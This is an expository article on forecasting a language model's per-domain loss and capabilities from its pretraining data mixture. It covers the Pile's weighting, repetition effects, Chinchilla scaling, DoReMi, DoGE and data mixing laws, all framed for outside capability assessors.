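# Predicting what a language model will be good at from the proportions of its pretraining data

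## Data mixtures and what an assessor would want to predict

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a scrap of code. Developers build a model mainly by pretraining, which runs the network through an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to make each actual next token a little more probable. Later training shapes how the model answers questions and follows instructions, but much of its knowledge of law, chemistry or programming comes from the pretraining text.

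Developers divide that text into named parts called domains, defined by source (the code-hosting site GitHub, the preprint server arXiv) or by topic (biology, law), and decide how often the training run draws from each. The resulting list of proportions, which sum to 1, is the data mixture. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that these proportions have a large effect both on how well a model predicts unseen text and on how accurately it performs tasks.

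An assessor, meaning a person or body outside the development team that judges whether a model has a dangerous capability, has a practical interest in predicting a model's abilities from its data mixture. Suppose a developer raises the share of biology papers from 3 to 6 percent and changes nothing else about the next training run. Could the assessor predict how much better the new model will be at, say, finding the fault in a failed virology experiment?

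### Proportion, quantity and repetition

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe a public collection of mostly English text that they assembled from 22 sources, 825 GiB in all (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes). They did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. Six of them show the pattern:

| Domain | Size before weighting | Share of the raw collection | Share of the mixture | Passes |
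|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (filtered web pages) | 227.1 GiB | 27.5% | 18.1% | 1 |
| GitHub | 95.2 GiB | 11.5% | 7.6% | 1 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90.3 GiB | 10.9% | 14.4% | 2 |
| arXiv | 56.2 GiB | 6.8% | 9.0% | 2 |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 51.2 GiB | 6.2% | 6.1% | 1.5 |
| English Wikipedia | 6.4 GiB | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3 |

GitHub and PubMed Central are nearly the same size, but PubMed Central has almost twice GitHub's share of the mixture because a model trained on the Pile goes through PubMed Central twice for every pass over GitHub. GitHub's 7.6 percent share is measured in bytes. Its share of tokens is larger because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) produces shorter tokens from code than from ordinary prose.

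A domain's proportion alone also doesn't determine how many of its tokens the model sees or how often they repeat. If a training run processes D tokens in total, a domain with share h contributes Dh tokens, and if the domain has only n distinct tokens, the run must go through it Dh/n times. With its weights applied, the Pile comes to roughly 395 billion tokens. Wikipedia supplies about 2 billion distinct ones, assuming the collection's average rate of tokens per byte. At a share of 1.5 percent, the model goes through Wikipedia three times. Raising the share to 10 percent requires about 40 billion tokens from Wikipedia, or 20 passes. Keeping the share at 1.5 percent and making the whole run ten times longer requires 30 passes, although the published mixture would be the same.

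Repeated text is worth less than new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on repeated data and found that up to four passes left the results almost unchanged compared with fresh text. Beyond that the value of each further pass decayed. They summarised the decay in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

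$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. In the Wikipedia example, three passes (6 billion tokens) are equivalent to about 5.7 billion fresh tokens, and twenty passes (40 billion) to about 23.5 billion. Wikipedia's proportion rises more than sixfold between the two cases, but the equivalent fresh data rises only about fourfold, and it can't exceed 32 billion tokens however many passes are made. This is only a rough guide, because they repeated whole datasets rather than one domain inside a mixture. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) models the loss on a scarce domain within a mixture as depending on both the domain's share and its size, so an assessor would need to know both.

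### Loss, domain by domain

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss. The evaluator takes text that the developer kept out of training, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred, and averages the negative logarithms. For a text of M tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Per-domain loss is the average loss per token on held-out text from a single domain. Because tokenizers split text differently, some researchers convert it to bits per byte, which does not depend on the split. Some kinds of text are inherently harder to predict than others, so a loss of 0.6 on code and 1.1 on novels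 does not mean that the model is better at code. Comparing two models on the same domain is informative.

Gao and colleagues trained three models with the same architecture and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text: one on the Pile, one on CC-100 (a filtered set of web pages) and one on unfiltered web pages. On held-out web text, the models scored 1.00, 1.09 and 1.03 bits per byte respectively, where lower is better. The differences were much larger in domains that CC-100 largely lacks. On GitHub, the models scored 0.56, 1.65 and 0.93, and on arXiv papers, the model trained on the Pile scored 0.79 while the one trained on CC-100 scored 1.82.

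The same experiment shows that two test sets from the same domain can rank models differently. The model trained on unfiltered web pages beat the CC-100 model on the Pile's Wikipedia text (1.03 against 1.18 bits per byte) but did clearly worse on WikiText, which also consists of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) there was 11.75 against 8.27. Differences in how the articles were chosen and formatted may explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, the loss on Wikipedia depends on the test set, and the same is presumably true of the loss on biology.

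### The standard scaling law and what it leaves out

Developers already forecast loss routinely, with a scaling law: a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The standard version dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 models in the work that produced the model Chinchilla:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

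E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by about 0.03.

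This formula has no variable for the data mixture. Its constants describe models trained on one particular mixture, and a different mixture could have different constants. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that have since added the proportions as a variable.

Total training compute is a still coarser guide. A common approximation is 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a forecast from compute cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, let alone distinguish one kind of data from another. Even a forecast from both model size and amount of data would have been the same for all three models that Gao and colleagues trained. Rules that call for a new assessment once training compute passes some threshold have the same limitation, because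 a developer can double the share of biology data without increasing compute.

The average loss might not reveal the change either. If a model's loss falls by 0.3 on a domain that makes up 2 percent of the held-out text, the average falls by 0.006, about a fifth of what Chinchilla would have gained from twice as many tokens. Proportions also sum to 1, so the extra biology displaced other data, and a slightly higher loss on that kind of text could cancel even this small improvement.

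### Small models in place of the large one

The direct way to learn what a mixture does is to train the large model on it, but that takes too much compute to do more than a few times. Researchers therefore use proxy models, small models trained to learn how a mixture will affect a larger one, the target model. By the 6ND approximation, training a proxy with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 1/490,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so 500 proxies, each with a different mixture, would together take about a thousandth of the compute of one target run that size.

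The mixture that works best on the proxies may not be best at larger scales. Some methods use it unchanged, while others adjust it for scale. *AutoScale* (2024) finds the best composition at small scales and uses it to predict the best composition at larger ones.

Repetition is one reason the best proportion can change with the length of a run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed WikiText, which has only 117 million tokens, with a web crawl too large to need repeating, and looked for the proportion of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, they predicted the best proportion for a full run from runs one sixteenth as long. The prediction was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the largest error possible. A high proportion of WikiText looks good in a short run, where the model makes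 few passes over it, but at the same proportion the full run makes sixteen times as many passes.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues shrank WikiText by the same factor as the run, so that the number of passes matched. This cut the error to 0.10, but for their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the matched short runs did worse than the unmatched ones (0.55 against 0.25). They also varied only the length of training and kept model size fixed, so their remedy does not address the difference in size between a proxy and its target.

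### Early attempts to predict from composition

Researchers were using data composition to forecast performance before the current methods for language models appeared. *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources* (Hashimoto, 2021) predicts a model's loss from the size and composition of its training set. Hashimoto used the theory of optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing informative experiments, to derive a fairly simple rational function (a ratio of polynomials) whose coefficients a developer can estimate from a few training runs. On two standard supervised learning tasks, its predictions had an r² of about 0.9, meaning that they accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in performance, even when he extrapolated well beyond the runs he had fitted. On machine translation and question answering, the r² was about 0.83, and many rival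 methods did worse than chance on those tasks.

These models were trained for particular tasks, not for general pretraining, but the result suggested that one could model the effect of composition. Kang, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport*, objected that the fit for a law of this kind was numerically unstable and tended to fail on mixtures it had not covered. They also objected that the number of coefficients grew with the square of the number of sources, which would mean hundreds for a collection with 22 domains. Their deeper objection was that the law treated the effects of composition and size as separable. If that were true, the best mixture for a small dataset would also be the best for a large one, and small proxy runs would be enough to find it. The results of Zhou and colleagues are evidence against separability, at least where a domain is scarce.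 Without matched repetition, the best share of WikiText fell steadily as runs became longer.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, approached composition from another side and asked how much training on one kind of text helps with another. At OpenAI they trained models on Python code in three ways: from scratch, after pretraining on English text, and after pretraining on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages. In the latter two cases the Python came in a second round of training, or fine-tuning. They measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data, as the extra Python that a model starting from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. As long as Python was scarce, this transferred data followed a power law:

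$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\,a} \, N^{\,b}$$

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000 and a was 0.18. For the half-code mix, k was 210,000 and a was 0.096. The exponent b was 0.38 in both cases, so changing the pretraining mixture altered how much transferred but not how the benefit grew with model size.

An assessor could use the coefficients to forecast how one change to the pretraining mixture affects transfer to Python. With 300,000 characters of Python available for fine-tuning, replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages multiplies the transferred data by about 3.8. The factor rises to about 11 when there is almost no Python for fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger effect.

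One of their checks matters more for an assessor than the main result. The supposedly plain text might have contained some Python, so they deliberately added Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text, the amount that would have explained the larger models' skill if stray code had been the whole cause. If it had been, the addition should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but that amount grew by a factor of 4.5. Most of the original skill had therefore come from text that was not Python, and adding 0.3 percent Python was enough to increase it several times over. A model can have some skill in a domain that is absent from its mixture, and changing a domain's share by a few tenths of a percentage point can have a large effect.

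The work tested only Python as a target, and the power law no longer held once Python data became plentiful. The team did not find a good formula for models trained from scratch, so they could predict relative gains but not the loss itself. They left several problems open, including how to predict, with little compute, the ideal pretraining ratio of two datasets for performance on a third.

### Three predictions in a row

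To work out how a change in the mixture will change a capability, the assessor has to make three predictions and rely on all of them.

One step is to predict the loss on each domain from the data mixture. Hashimoto's formula was an early version of this prediction, and this step has the most direct measurements behind it. The assessor must still choose which domain's loss matters. No training set has a domain for finding the fault in a failed virology experiment, and the relevant text may be scattered across journal papers, textbooks and discussion forums.

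Another runs from loss to performance on a task. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the capability being assessed, so a model with a lower loss can still do worse on the task. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues trained show this. The model trained on unfiltered web pages had a lower loss than the CC-100 model on all three of the Pile's collections of books, which suggested it would do better on fiction. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, it got 43.8 percent right and the CC-100 model got 49.7 percent. An assessor who predicted every loss perfectly and ranked the two models by their losses on books would have put them in the wrong order for LAMBADA.

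The remaining prediction is from small models to large ones. Researchers can afford to establish the other two relations only on small proxy models, which are likely to lack a dangerous capability entirely. A model with 100 million parameters cannot find the flaw in an experiment, whatever mixture it was trained on, so for such a task researchers may have only the small model's loss to extrapolate from, not a score.

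Errors accumulate along the way, but the assessor's task is in one respect easier than the developer's. The developer wants the best mixture or the exact loss, while the assessor wants the difference between two models, one before the change in data and one after it. Any error that is the same for both models cancels, so a formula that always predicts a loss 0.05 too low would still give the right difference. Errors that vary with the mixture do not cancel. The error that Zhou and colleagues found is one of these, because it grows with the share of the scarce domain, which is what the developer has changed.

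## DoReMi: reweighting domains by their excess loss

Developers used to set the data mixture by judgment, as Gao and colleagues did for the Pile, or by training models on many mixtures and keeping the mixture that scored best on a chosen set of tasks. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) argues that the second approach can require training thousands of models and may produce a mixture that suits only those tasks. Its method, Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, needs two small training runs and doesn't use any tasks to choose the mixture. It remains a common baseline, and *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with it.

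### The algorithm

The first run trains a small reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, such as the Pile's default proportions. Its loss on a piece of text roughly measures how predictable that text is for a model of its size.

The second run trains a proxy model of the same size from scratch. Each batch samples all domains at equal rates. At every step the algorithm computes each domain's excess loss, which is how much higher the proxy's loss is than the reference model's on the same tokens. Tokens on which the proxy already does better count as zero. The algorithm then multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

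$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i \, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j \, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}$$

Here α_i is the weight of domain i, λ_i is its excess loss, and η is the step size, which Xie and colleagues set to 1.

Suppose three domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The exponentials are 1.49, 1.11 and 1, which add up to 3.60, so the new weights are about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the first domain would have about 94 percent of the weight. They normally change, because the weights also scale the proxy's loss on each domain when it updates its parameters. The proxy therefore learns faster on the heavily weighted domain, and the excess loss there shrinks.

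After each update, the algorithm blends in the uniform mixture at 0.1 percent. This lowers the first weight in the example by less than 0.0001, but it keeps every weight above zero. The updates are multiplicative, so a weight that reached zero could never recover.

The recommended mixture is the average of the weights over the whole run. Averaging matters because the weights fluctuate sharply throughout training, as Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. They attribute this to noisy losses from small batches that are each used only once. The average also depends on the length of the run. Xie and colleagues saw some domains start with very high weights that fell within the first 50,000 steps, so a shorter run would have given those domains higher average weights.

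Finally, the developer discards both small models and trains the target model in the ordinary way on data sampled in the recommended proportions.

### The minimax objective

The second run searches for a solution to this problem, where θ stands for the proxy's parameters and L_i for the loss on domain i:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\mathrm{ref}} \right]$$

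For any given proxy, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the domain with the highest excess loss, so training the proxy against that weighting lowers its worst excess loss. This is a form of group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, a family of methods that train a model to do well on every group in its data, including small groups that hardly affect the average. Xie and colleagues took the optimiser from 2020 work by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO is usually used to produce a robust model, but DoReMi keeps only the weights.

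Using the raw loss in the objective would give the most weight to the noisiest data, as Xie (2023) explains in a blog post also titled *DoReMi*. Every domain has its own irreducible loss, and a domain full of random identifiers would always have the highest loss, however much of it the model saw. Subtracting the reference model's loss removes most of this difference. The remaining loss is large only where the reference model's lower loss shows that a model of that size can do better.

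Xie and colleagues tested each term of the subtraction separately with models of 280 million parameters. The Pile's default mixture gave an average loss of 2.32 across domains, and DoReMi's gave 2.13. When they used only the proxy's loss, which favours hard domains, the average rose to 2.62, and the loss on the worst domain rose too. When they used only the reference model's loss with its sign reversed, which favours easy domains, the average was 4.18.

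### Experiments on the Pile and GLaM

In the main experiment, the reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters and the target model had 8 billion. The target trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. The two small runs together used 8 percent as much compute as the target run.

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on five tasks in which the model produces an answer after seeing one example. Average accuracy rose from 20.0 percent with the default mixture to 26.6 percent with DoReMi's. The DoReMi model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, about 2.6 times sooner. Including the small runs, this took a little under half the compute used to train the default model.

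They also ran DoReMi with a 1-billion-parameter proxy. The table shows the recommended shares for seven of the Pile's 22 domains and the loss of the resulting 8-billion-parameter models.

| Domain | Default share | Share, 280M proxy | Share, 1B proxy | Loss, default | Loss, 280M proxy | Loss, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
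| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 1.66 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.55 |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| arXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.64 | 1.38 | 1.51 |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.53 |

The default shares differ from those that Gao and colleagues published because Xie and colleagues counted tokens instead of bytes. But that alone doesn't seem enough to explain the gap for Wikipedia, which has a default share of 9.2 percent and a published share of 1.5 percent.

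The second dataset was the one Google built for its GLaM model. GLaM's developers had already tuned the proportions using models' performance on tasks, so DoReMi's mixture could be compared with theirs. The first round of DoReMi used a reference model trained on equal proportions, and the resulting mixture performed no better than equal proportions. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model on that mixture and ran the procedure again. The second round's mixture performed about as well as the tuned one, and a third round barely changed the weights.

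The first round gave forums 16 percent and conversations 10 percent. The second gave them 4 and 22 percent, much closer to the tuned values of 2 and 27. Only the reference mixture changed between rounds, so a domain's weight depends heavily on what the reference model learned.

### Lower loss on less data

Using domain weights from the 280M proxy, DoReMi cut PubMed Central's share of the training data by a factor of 23, which reduced it from about 11 billion tokens to about half a billion over the run. The target model's loss still fell on all 22 domains, including PubMed Central and the 12 others whose share was cut.

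Xie and colleagues hypothesize that very predictable domains need few examples and very noisy ones offer little to learn. A developer could then cut both with little loss and use the tokens for domains in between, where what the model learns would transfer to the rest. They illustrate the claim about predictable and noisy domains with a toy language of three words. In domain A the same word always appears, in domain B the words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and in domain C all three are equally likely. The model initially gives all words equal probability in every domain. This is already correct for domain C, so samples from it can only add noise to the estimate. Given 500 samples, DoReMi assigned 39 percent to A, 61 percent to B and none to C, and the model improved on all three domains compared with equal shares.

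No real domain resembles C, because an untrained model can't already predict text like PubMed Central's well. The toy example also excludes transfer between domains, which is probably the larger part of the explanation. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that a model learns a good deal about Python from ordinary text, and general web pages contain a lot of medical text.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. When Xie and colleagues used proxy and target models of equal size, all 22 domains improved only at 280 million parameters. At 510 million, 15 improved, and at 1 billion, 19 did. The reported losses are also strangely uniform. The default 8-billion-parameter model has losses between 1.58 and 1.71 on every domain, including both code and philosophy papers, whereas other researchers consistently find code much easier to predict than prose.

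Even so, the result is evidence against reading a smaller share as a weaker capability. The Pile's three biomedical domains (the two PubMed collections and a set of grant abstracts) make up 19.7 percent of the default mixture and 2.2 percent of the mixture from the 280M proxy. The model still got better at predicting biomedical text, although an assessor might have taken the cut for a safety measure.

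### How much the weights depend on the set-up

With the 1B proxy, the same three domains receive 17.0 percent. PubMed Abstracts gets 13 times the share it got with the 280M proxy, but the target model's loss on it is higher, at 1.55 against 1.44. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several good mixtures and that the optimiser works less well on larger proxies. The 1B proxy itself does worse on every domain than a model of the same size trained on the default mixture.

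The gain in accuracy also depends on the proxy. With proxies of 70 million, 150 million and 1 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter target gained 1.1, 2.5 and 2.3 points over the default mixture. The headline gain of 6.5 points came from the fourth proxy size, which gave the best result. All four mixtures beat the default, so changing the proxy affects the domain weights more than it affects whether the mixture helps.

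The benefit can disappear when the weights are used with a different tokenizer. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile with a tokenizer vocabulary of 50,000, whereas Xie and colleagues had used one of 256,000. Average perplexity was 0.7 percent worse with the published DoReMi weights than with the default mixture, but 2.6 percent better than the default with weights that the DoReMi team recalculated for the smaller vocabulary. It was still unclear why the tokenizer mattered this much.

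### DoGE: weighting by gradient alignment

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) argue in *DoGE* that DoReMi optimizes the wrong objective. Developers usually want a low average loss, but DoReMi trains its proxy model to match the reference model's loss. Once the proxy does so on every domain, the excess losses are zero and the domain weights stop changing, even if the reference model is poor.

Their alternative, Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation, needs only a proxy. It relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss on a domain is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. If the gradients for two domains point in similar directions, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. DoGE scores each domain j by the inner product of its gradient with the sum of the gradients of all domains:

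$$W_j = \left\langle \nabla L_j(\theta), \; \sum_i \nabla L_i(\theta) \right\rangle$$

The score is high if learning from domain j helps the model on the other domains, or if domain j's own gradient is large because the model still has much to learn there. DoGE then updates the weights with the same kind of exponential rule as DoReMi, using W_j in place of the excess loss, and likewise averages them over the run.

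Fan and colleagues ran DoGE and DoReMi on SlimPajama, a collection with seven domains, using proxies with 82 million parameters and a target with 684 million. Equal proportions gave an average perplexity of 16.5, DoGE 15.8 and DoReMi 17.2. Giving DoReMi's two small models five times as much training lowered its perplexity to 16.1. DoGE's weights also depended less on the size of the proxy. Increasing it from 60 million to 82 million parameters changed DoGE's weights by an average of 1.5 percentage points per domain, compared with 3.7 for DoReMi. These proxies differ in size by less than a factor of two, far less than the gap between any proxy and a frontier model.

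DoGE can also target a domain that is missing from the training data, which is closer to an assessor's problem, by replacing the sum of gradients with the gradient on that domain. When Fan and colleagues removed GitHub and made it the target, DoGE gave 69 percent of the weight to Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site that contains a lot of code. Perplexity on GitHub fell from 6.7 with equal proportions to 5.1, almost as low as the 5.0 of a model that had GitHub in its mixture. Other domains could not substitute for an encyclopedia's facts in the same way. With Wikipedia as the missing target, perplexity fell only from 58 to 54, while a model trained on Wikipedia reached 18.

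### A recommended mixture without a forecast

Suppose again that a developer raises biology from 3 to 6 percent. DoReMi might recommend 1 percent or 15, depending on the proxy, but it doesn't predict the loss on biology at 3 percent or at 6. A high excess loss means that the proxy lags behind the reference model on a domain, but the developer can't infer from it how far the loss would fall if the domain's share doubled.

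The assessor also cannot recover a forecast from the records of the run. *Olmix* (2026) contrasts DoReMi and DoGE, which adjust the domain weights during one or two proxy runs, with methods that train many proxies on fixed mixtures. When the weights change at every step, the proxy's final loss does not correspond to any particular mixture, even the recommended one. DoReMi's 280M proxy had an average loss of 2.27, while an ordinary model of the same size trained on the recommended mixture had 2.13. New data also require a new run, as *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) notes of DoReMi and similar methods. *Aioli* (Chen, 2024) argues that such methods do contain an implicit formula linking loss to proportions, but that the formula is inaccurate.

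DoGE is closer to a forecast because its score estimates how much the next small training step on a domain would lower the target loss. An assessor with virology protocols and samples of the developer's domains could use a small open model to estimate which domains would most reduce loss on the protocols. That would show which changes in the mixture deserve attention, and it might identify a relevant domain that nobody had labelled as biology. But the estimate holds for a single step of a small model, and adding up such steps over a whole run of a much larger model would be guesswork. To quantify the effect of the developer's change, the assessor needs losses from models trained on different fixed mixtures.

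## Data mixing laws: a formula for the loss on each domain

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained small models on many fixed mixtures and looked for a formula that would predict the loss on each domain for a mixture they had not tried. The formula they settled on gives the loss on domain i, for training data with M domains, as

$$L_i(r_1,\dots,r_M) = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\right)$$

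Here r_j is the share of domain j in the mixture. The constant c_i is the part of the loss on domain i that no change of mixture can remove, k_i scales the rest (the reducible part), and t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. The formula holds for one model size and one length of training, so a larger model or a longer run needs new coefficients.

### Diminishing returns in an invented example

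Suppose a developer mixes code with ordinary web text, and the formula for the loss on code has c = 1.0, k = 1.5, and t = −3 for code and 0 for web text. The loss on code is then 1.0 + 1.5 × e^(−3r), where r is the share of code in the mixture.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Fall in loss from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 0.044 |
| 5% | 2.29 | 0.038 |
| 20% | 1.82 | 0.024 |
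| 40% | 1.45 | 0.013 |
| 80% | 1.14 | 0.004 |

With these coefficients, raising the proportion of code from 5 to 20 percent lowers the loss by 0.47, while the larger increase from 20 to 40 percent lowers it by only 0.37. Every additional 23 percentage points of code halve the reducible part of the loss. An assessor might worry about a change of the size of 3 to 6 percent, which lowers the loss from 2.37 to 2.25.

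### Why an exponential

Ye and colleagues began with two domains, GitHub and the Pile's filtered web pages (Pile-CC). They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25 to 75 percent GitHub, for 30 billion tokens each. After they subtracted a constant from the losses, the logarithm of the remainder was linear in GitHub's share, as it would be if the loss were a constant plus an exponential function of that share.

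Most scaling laws are power laws, but Ye and colleagues rejected that form because its predicted loss goes to infinity as a domain's share of the data approaches zero. Real losses stay moderate even on a domain missing from the mixture, because the model learns something about it from the other domains.

They then added a third domain, the book collection Books3, and trained on 32 mixtures spaced 12.5 percentage points apart. They considered only formulas that treat all domains alike and that reduce to the simple exponential when there are two domains. They fitted four candidates to 24 of the mixtures and tested them on the other eight. The last three columns give the average error on those eight.

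| Formula for the loss on one domain | Coefficients | GitHub | Books3 | Pile-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + Σ k_j exp(t_j r_j) | 7 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| c + k Σ exp(t_j r_j) | 5 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| c + k exp(Π t_j r_j) | 5 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| c + k exp(Σ t_j r_j) | 5 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Always guessing the middle of the observed range | – | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

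The formula with a product (Π) fails because the product is zero whenever any domain is absent, so the formula gives the same loss for every mixture that lacks a domain. Shukor and colleagues also had trouble fitting it when they later refitted all four candidates to 200-million-parameter models trained on 25 mixtures. The choice was between the first formula and the last, which are about equally accurate. Ye and colleagues chose the last because it has fewer coefficients, although eight test mixtures are not many for comparing the two.

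The smaller formula is also less flexible, because its predicted loss on a domain can only rise or only fall as a developer moves steadily from one mixture to another. The average loss over several domains can still be lowest at a balanced mixture, since one domain's loss rises as another's falls. The seven-coefficient formula allows a single domain's loss to fall and then rise, which matters for at least one pair of domains.

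The formula is also weak at very small shares. In the invented example, the first 0.3 percent of code lowers the loss by only 0.013. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, adding the same small share of Python had a large effect, so the true curve may be much steeper near zero than an exponential fitted to a grid with no shares between zero and 12.5 percent. Ye and colleagues spaced the shares by repeated halving in their later experiments, which covers small shares better.

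### What the cross-domain coefficients mean

Only the differences between the coefficients t_ij for domain i have a fixed meaning, and they describe what happens when one domain replaces another. The shares sum to 1, so adding the same number to all the coefficients for domain i and rescaling k_i to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. This qualifies Ye and colleagues' reading, in which a negative t_ij is a sign that training on domain j helps the model on domain i and a positive one is a sign that it does harm.

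The effect appears if the invented example also includes a programming forum, with a coefficient of −1 for the loss on code. A mixture of 20 percent code, 30 percent forum and 50 percent web text gives a loss of 1.61. If the developer raises code to 30 percent by cutting web text, the loss falls to 1.45. If the developer makes room for the code by cutting forum text instead, the loss falls only to 1.50. An assessor who knows that a developer doubled the share of biology therefore also needs to know what the biology replaced.

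For a comparison of two mixtures, the law simplifies. If the shares change by Δr_j and the loss goes from L_i to L_i′, then

$$L_i' - c_i = (L_i - c_i)\,\exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij}\,\Delta r_j\right)$$

An assessor who can measure the existing model's loss doesn't need k_i. If the coefficient is −3 relative to the displaced text, raising the share from 3 to 6 percent removes 8.6 percent of the reducible loss. The reduction is 5.8 percent if the coefficient is actually −2, and 11.3 percent if it is −4. So a rough estimate of t would give a usable range, as long as the law holds at the target model's size.

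Ye and colleagues estimated the coefficients for five broad parts of the Pile: academic text, internet text, prose, dialogue, and symbolic text (code and mathematics). The loss on each domain depended most on that domain's own share of the data, and most effects between domains were close to zero. But dialogue data made the model better at internet text, and symbolic data made it worse at prose.

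The same formula also fitted the losses on two overlapping domains that Ye and colleagues built. One was half Wikipedia and half web crawl, and the other was half Wikipedia and half arXiv.

### Test text that matches no domain

A set of virology protocols would not correspond to any single domain in a developer's list. For such text Ye and colleagues assume that it is a blend of K hidden domains, each of which follows the law, and they estimate the weights w_i of the blend together with the other coefficients:

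$$L(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \left[ c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\right)\right]$$

They tested this on a blend of the five parts of the Pile. When K was at least five, the errors were smaller than when they fitted the five losses separately and added them up. Making K much too large did no harm, so they used 30 from then on.

With seven training domains and 30 hidden ones, the formula has about 300 unknown numbers, which Ye and colleagues fitted to 20 mixtures. They averaged many fits to keep the predictions stable. Fitting so many unknowns to so few mixtures can work for prediction, because the domains' shares lie between 0 and 1 and a new mixture usually falls among those already tried. But it means that nobody can read the individual coefficients as facts about the data, and they concede that this version is harder to interpret.

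*BiMix* (2024), which proposes a rival law, objects that the number of coefficients grows too fast with the number of domains. The simple law needs 528 coefficients for the Pile's 22 domains. Kang and colleagues had made the same objection to Hashimoto's formula. Ye and colleagues reply that the number of training runs need not grow as fast, because most cross-domain effects are negligible. With 8 to 20 mixtures, their errors for seven domains were not dramatically larger than for three. However, for each number of mixtures they drew several sets and kept the one with the lowest error, so a developer with only one set should expect larger errors.

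### From small runs to a large model

Fitting the law directly to a large model would require training that model many times. A developer also can't just reuse the best mixture for a small model, because the ranking of mixtures changes with model size and length of training. When Ye and colleagues compared 20 mixtures, the largest group that kept the same relative order had 10 mixtures across several model sizes and 11 across different lengths of training.

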